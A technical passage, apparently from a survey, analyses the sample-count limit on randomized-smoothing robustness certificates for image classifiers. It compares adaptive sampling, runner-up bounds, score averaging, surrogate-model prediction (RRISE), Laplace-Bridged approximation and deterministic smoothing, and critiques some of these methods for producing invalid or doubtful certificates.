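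If the final bound uses only fresh votes, it can use the full α, because those votes were not used to choose n. The usual limit for the input's n then applies. Voráček notes that the promised maximum loss is only heuristic because it relies on the rough estimate. This matters most near p_A = 1. With 100 votes in the first batch, inputs with p_A = 0.999 and p_A = 0.999999 usually look identical, although the second could gain far more radius from a large number of samples.

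Moving samples between inputs can raise the limit for some of them without increasing the total. If half of the inputs have split votes and need only 10,000 samples each, the other half can have 190,000 each for an average of 100,000. The second half's limit then rises from 3.81σ to 3.97σ.

Park and colleagues tested a similar method on CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10,000 samples. It used 5,883 on average when the target was to lose at most 1% of the radius, and 2,373 when the target was 5%. On ImageNet the savings can be small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 110 seconds per image for the 2022 method and 124 for standard smoothing, but certified accuracy at radius 1 was 30.4% with the 2022 method, compared with 34.6% for standard smoothing. Voráček's betting method took 25 seconds and reached 34.2%.

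### Bounding the runner-up

When the votes against the top label are spread over several other labels, bounding the runner-up's probability separately gives a larger radius than the one-sided formula.

Nobody knows in advance which label is the runner-up. Bounding every label separately means dividing α by the number of labels, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* argues that dividing α by only two, for the top label and the apparent runner-up, is invalid because the bounds depend on each other. Its method uses a first batch of 100 votes to sort the labels into groups: the top label, the runner-up and all the others together. If the others together have more votes than the runner-up, the method splits labels off from them. It then draws fresh votes and bounds each group's probability, dividing α by the number of groups, which is usually three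 to five.

This can certify inputs on which CERTIFY abstains. Suppose the top label gets 50% of 10,000 votes, the runner-up 20%, and two other labels 15% each. The top label has no majority, so the one-sided formula gives no certified radius. With four groups, the radius is about 0.37σ.

After a unanimous vote, a separate bound on the runner-up doesn't help, and dividing α makes the radius slightly smaller than CERTIFY's. With three groups, the radius is σΦ⁻¹((α/3)^(1/n)), which for 10,000 votes is 3.16σ instead of 3.20σ. Dividing α by 1,000 would reduce it to 2.99σ.

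The same paper proposes a larger radius for classifiers whose scores can't change faster than a known rate. This condition excludes the half-space classifier, the worst case in the original theorem, because its output jumps at the boundary. But the improvement vanishes as p_A approaches 1, so it doesn't help where the sample limit matters. The larger radius also requires a proven bound on the rate of change around the input. The experiments use an estimate instead, so the paper presents their radii as approximations.

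### Scores instead of votes

Voting discards information, because each noise sample counts as one vote for "cat" whether f's score for "cat" is 0.51 or 0.99. In *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, Liang (2025) averages the scores instead. The smoothed classifier then returns the label with the highest average score, and the radius theorem applies to that average as it does to p_A.

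The average score needs a confidence bound that works for numbers between 0 and 1. One option is the empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the scores vary little. But it is always at least 7 ln(1/α)/(3n) below the measured average, even when all the scores are equal. After 100,000 scores of exactly 1, it gives a radius of about 3.6σ, less than the 3.81σ from an ordinary vote.

A better bound for scores could reduce this loss but could not get past the limit. Some classifiers give only scores of 0 or 1, so their scores are votes. A bound that is valid for all classifiers must be valid for these too, so after n scores of 1 it can't exceed α^(1/n).

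Scores slightly below 1 don't get around this limit. Suppose f gives scores near 0.999 to most noisy copies but a score of 0 to a share 1 − p of them. All n samples miss the zeros with probability pⁿ, and the user then sees the same high scores as if there were no zeros. A rule that always gave a lower bound above α^(1/n) on such scores would be wrong too often, by the same argument as for votes.

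Using scores instead of votes can even greatly reduce the radius. Suppose every noisy copy gets a score close to 0.9 for the top label, with a standard deviation of 0.03. From 1,000 copies, the lower bound on the average is about 0.88 and the radius is about 1.2σ. Those copies would all have voted for the same label, and 1,000 unanimous votes certify 2.46σ. A user can sharpen the scores by lowering the softmax temperature before averaging, which pushes the highest score towards 1 and the others towards 0 until, at the lowest temperatures, the scores become votes again.

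Liang also reports much larger radii from a second method, but they are not valid certificates because the method averages Φ⁻¹ of each score, while the theorem requires Φ⁻¹ of the average score. If half of the scores are 0.6 and half are 0.9999, the correct value is 0.84, but averaging the transformed scores gives 1.99. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with an approximation that stays finite, which reduces this error but doesn't rule it out.

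### Predicting the vote with a second model

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, does its sampling before any user submits an input. It runs f on up to 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and stores the vote shares. A second model, the surrogate, starts as a copy of f and learns to predict these shares from the clean image. In the main experiments, only the surrogate's last part is trained. A new input then takes one forward pass.

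The surrogate's predicted top-class probability, q_A, may be too high, so RRISE subtracts a fixed safety margin δ, which it chooses by conformal calibration. It draws real votes for each image in a calibration set and records how far q_A exceeds the Clopper–Pearson bound. It then sets δ so that the excess is larger than δ for only about a fraction γ of these images. The certified radius for a new input is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ). The total failure probability is β + γ, where β is the failure probability of each Clopper–Pearson bound.

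In the headline comparison, RRISE's certified accuracy at radius 0 is within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing with 10,000 samples on all four datasets. Both methods were allowed a failure probability of 25%, which is 250 times the usual 0.1%. Lower failure probabilities require a larger δ. Since q_A can't exceed 1, the largest radius RRISE could give to any input is σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). With the reported values of δ, that is:

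| Dataset | 25% failure | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | over 2.5σ | over 2.5σ | 1.48σ | 0.58σ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.05σ | 1.08σ | 0.77σ | 0.25σ |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99σ | 0.15σ | none | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.28σ | 0.44σ | 0.13σ | none |

For comparison, 100 unanimous votes certify 1.50σ with a failure probability of 0.1%.

The accuracy figures are doubtful. RRISE reports a certified accuracy of 33.91% on CIFAR-100 at all four failure levels, although at the 1% level the margin δ is 0.76 and no image can be certified. An earlier surrogate method in the same comparison has a δ of 0.98 on CIFAR-100 at the 25% level, yet its certified accuracy is listed as 17.76%. These figures are probably the percentage of images labeled correctly, with or without a certificate. If so, the 0.84-point gap is a difference in ordinary accuracy.

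RRISE doesn't really get past the sample limit either. Its proof shows that, except with probability γ, q_A − δ is no higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound that n fresh votes on the new input would give, and that bound is never above β^(1/n). On average, RRISE can therefore exceed the radius limit for its calibration samples on at most a share γ of inputs. With n = 10,000 votes per calibration image and β = 0.001, this limit is 3.20σ.

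### What an average guarantee means against an attacker

CERTIFY's failure probability comes from the noise, so it applies to each input separately. RRISE's failure probability also comes from the choice of input. At a total failure probability of 1%, its surrogate could overestimate p_A by more than δ on almost 1% of inputs, and running it again on those inputs would give the same estimates.

This is acceptable for someone who wants to know how robust a classifier is on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can search for inputs that the surrogate mislabels. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network that takes the image without noise, so a small perturbation may make it return the wrong label with q_A close to 1. The smoothed classifier might still label that image correctly, but RRISE doesn't run it. The guarantee that the two agree assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution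 as the calibration images, and an attacker's images don't. Park and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest monitoring or recalibrating when the inputs change, which doesn't protect against someone who chooses each input.

RRISE also has to make up for its initial computation, which on CIFAR-10 is mostly the 500 million forward passes on noisy training images. It breaks even after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs if the alternative uses 10,000 samples for each, and later if the alternative uses fewer. Against two adaptive methods, the paper lists break-even points on CIFAR-10 of about 181,000 and 211,000 inputs, which match the versions that allow a 5% loss of radius. Against the 1% versions used in the main comparison, the same compute figures give about 69,000 and 85,000. If the user only needs a yes or no at a small radius and Voráček's betting method takes 531 samples, RRISE breaks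 even only after more than 900,000 inputs.

### Replacing the noise with a formula

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method proposed in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, also avoids running f on noisy copies. It runs the network once and calculates how the noise would affect the result:

1. It computes how the network's internal features change with the input and assumes that they keep changing at that rate however large the noise is.
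2. It treats the scores before the softmax as Gaussian, with a mean and covariance calculated from the first step and from an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
3. It converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of label probabilities that add up to 1.
4. It draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often the candidate label has the highest probability, and puts the count into the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

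On an A100, this took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, less than a tenth of the time standard smoothing took.

Only the last step has an exact guarantee, and that guarantee is for the Dirichlet distribution. The first step assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28. The second step is an approximation even when the first is exact, and the third ignores the correlations between scores. The paper proves that when the scores vary little, the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces. This result doesn't cover the error from the first two steps, and the paper doesn't give a numerical value for its constant. The certificate also makes no deduction for the difference between the two distributions.

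Drawing ten million lists would take little extra time and raise the limit to 4.83σ, but the bound would still apply to the stand-in, not to f.

The paper's own results suggest that most of the certificates are false. It uses networks trained without noise, which usually fail on noisy images. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 real samples, standard smoothing gave 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images a correct certified label, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gave one to 85.4%. Too few samples can't explain the gap, because with 100,000 votes standard smoothing abstains only when the top label gets less than about 50.5% of them. On ImageNet the figures are 0.4% and 67.0%. At radius 1 on CIFAR-10, the new method certified 75.2% of images, even though the real smoothed classifier correctly labels less than a tenth of all the images without an attack.

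The fast calculation could still help users guess which inputs are worth sampling. To produce certificates, it would need a proven upper limit on the total error, which the user could subtract from the estimated probability before computing the radius.

### Trying every noise value

The limit exists because the user estimates p_A from a sample of the possible noise values. If the noise has only a few hundred possible values, the user can try them all and compute p_A exactly. The deterministic method of Levine and Feizi (2021) does this for ℓ1 perturbations.

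Their method randomly rounds each pixel's value instead of adding noise to it. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each pixel, the method cuts the number line into intervals of length 2λ, starting from a random position, and replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part of its interval that lies between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes the pixel by r, its value moves to a different interval with probability r/(2λ). Otherwise f receives the same number as before. For a whole image, the chance that any pixel changes interval is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation divided by 2λ.

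This sum is a valid bound even if the cuts in different pixels depend on each other, so one random number can set the cuts for the whole image, with a fixed offset for each pixel. Standard images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so only 2λ × 255 positions matter. For λ = 1, the user runs f on all 510 versions of the image and counts the labels.

The result has no failure probability. If all 510 versions get the same label, p_A is exactly 1 and the radius is λ, whereas 510 random samples at α = 0.001 would give 0.97λ. The gain is larger when the versions get different labels. If 80% get the top label, the exact radius is 0.6λ, compared with about 0.48λ from 510 random samples. But the method has the same cap of λ as uniform noise.

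Levine and Feizi had already used the same idea in 2020 against attackers who can change everything inside a small square patch. One version gives f only a vertical strip of the image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so there are 32 possible strips, and the user can run f on every one. If the strips are 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 of them, so it can change at most 8 votes.

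Both methods work because a small attack leaves most of the copies unchanged. With Gaussian noise, every noisy copy of x + δ differs from the corresponding copy of x. A user could draw 1,000 Gaussian noise vectors once and define a smoothed classifier by those alone. The vote shares at x would be exact, but any perturbation would move all 1,000 copies to points where the user hasn't run f, and the theorem would give no radius.

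Replacing Gaussian noise with a grid of possible values doesn't solve the problem, because ℓ2 certificates depend on how the noise in all coordinates combines. Even with two values per coordinate, independent noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² combinations. No comparable deterministic method is in general use for Gaussian smoothing. The alternative is to analyze the network's internals and prove how it behaves across whole regions of the input space. The probabilistic verification methods described at the start have done this for networks with five or nine inputs.
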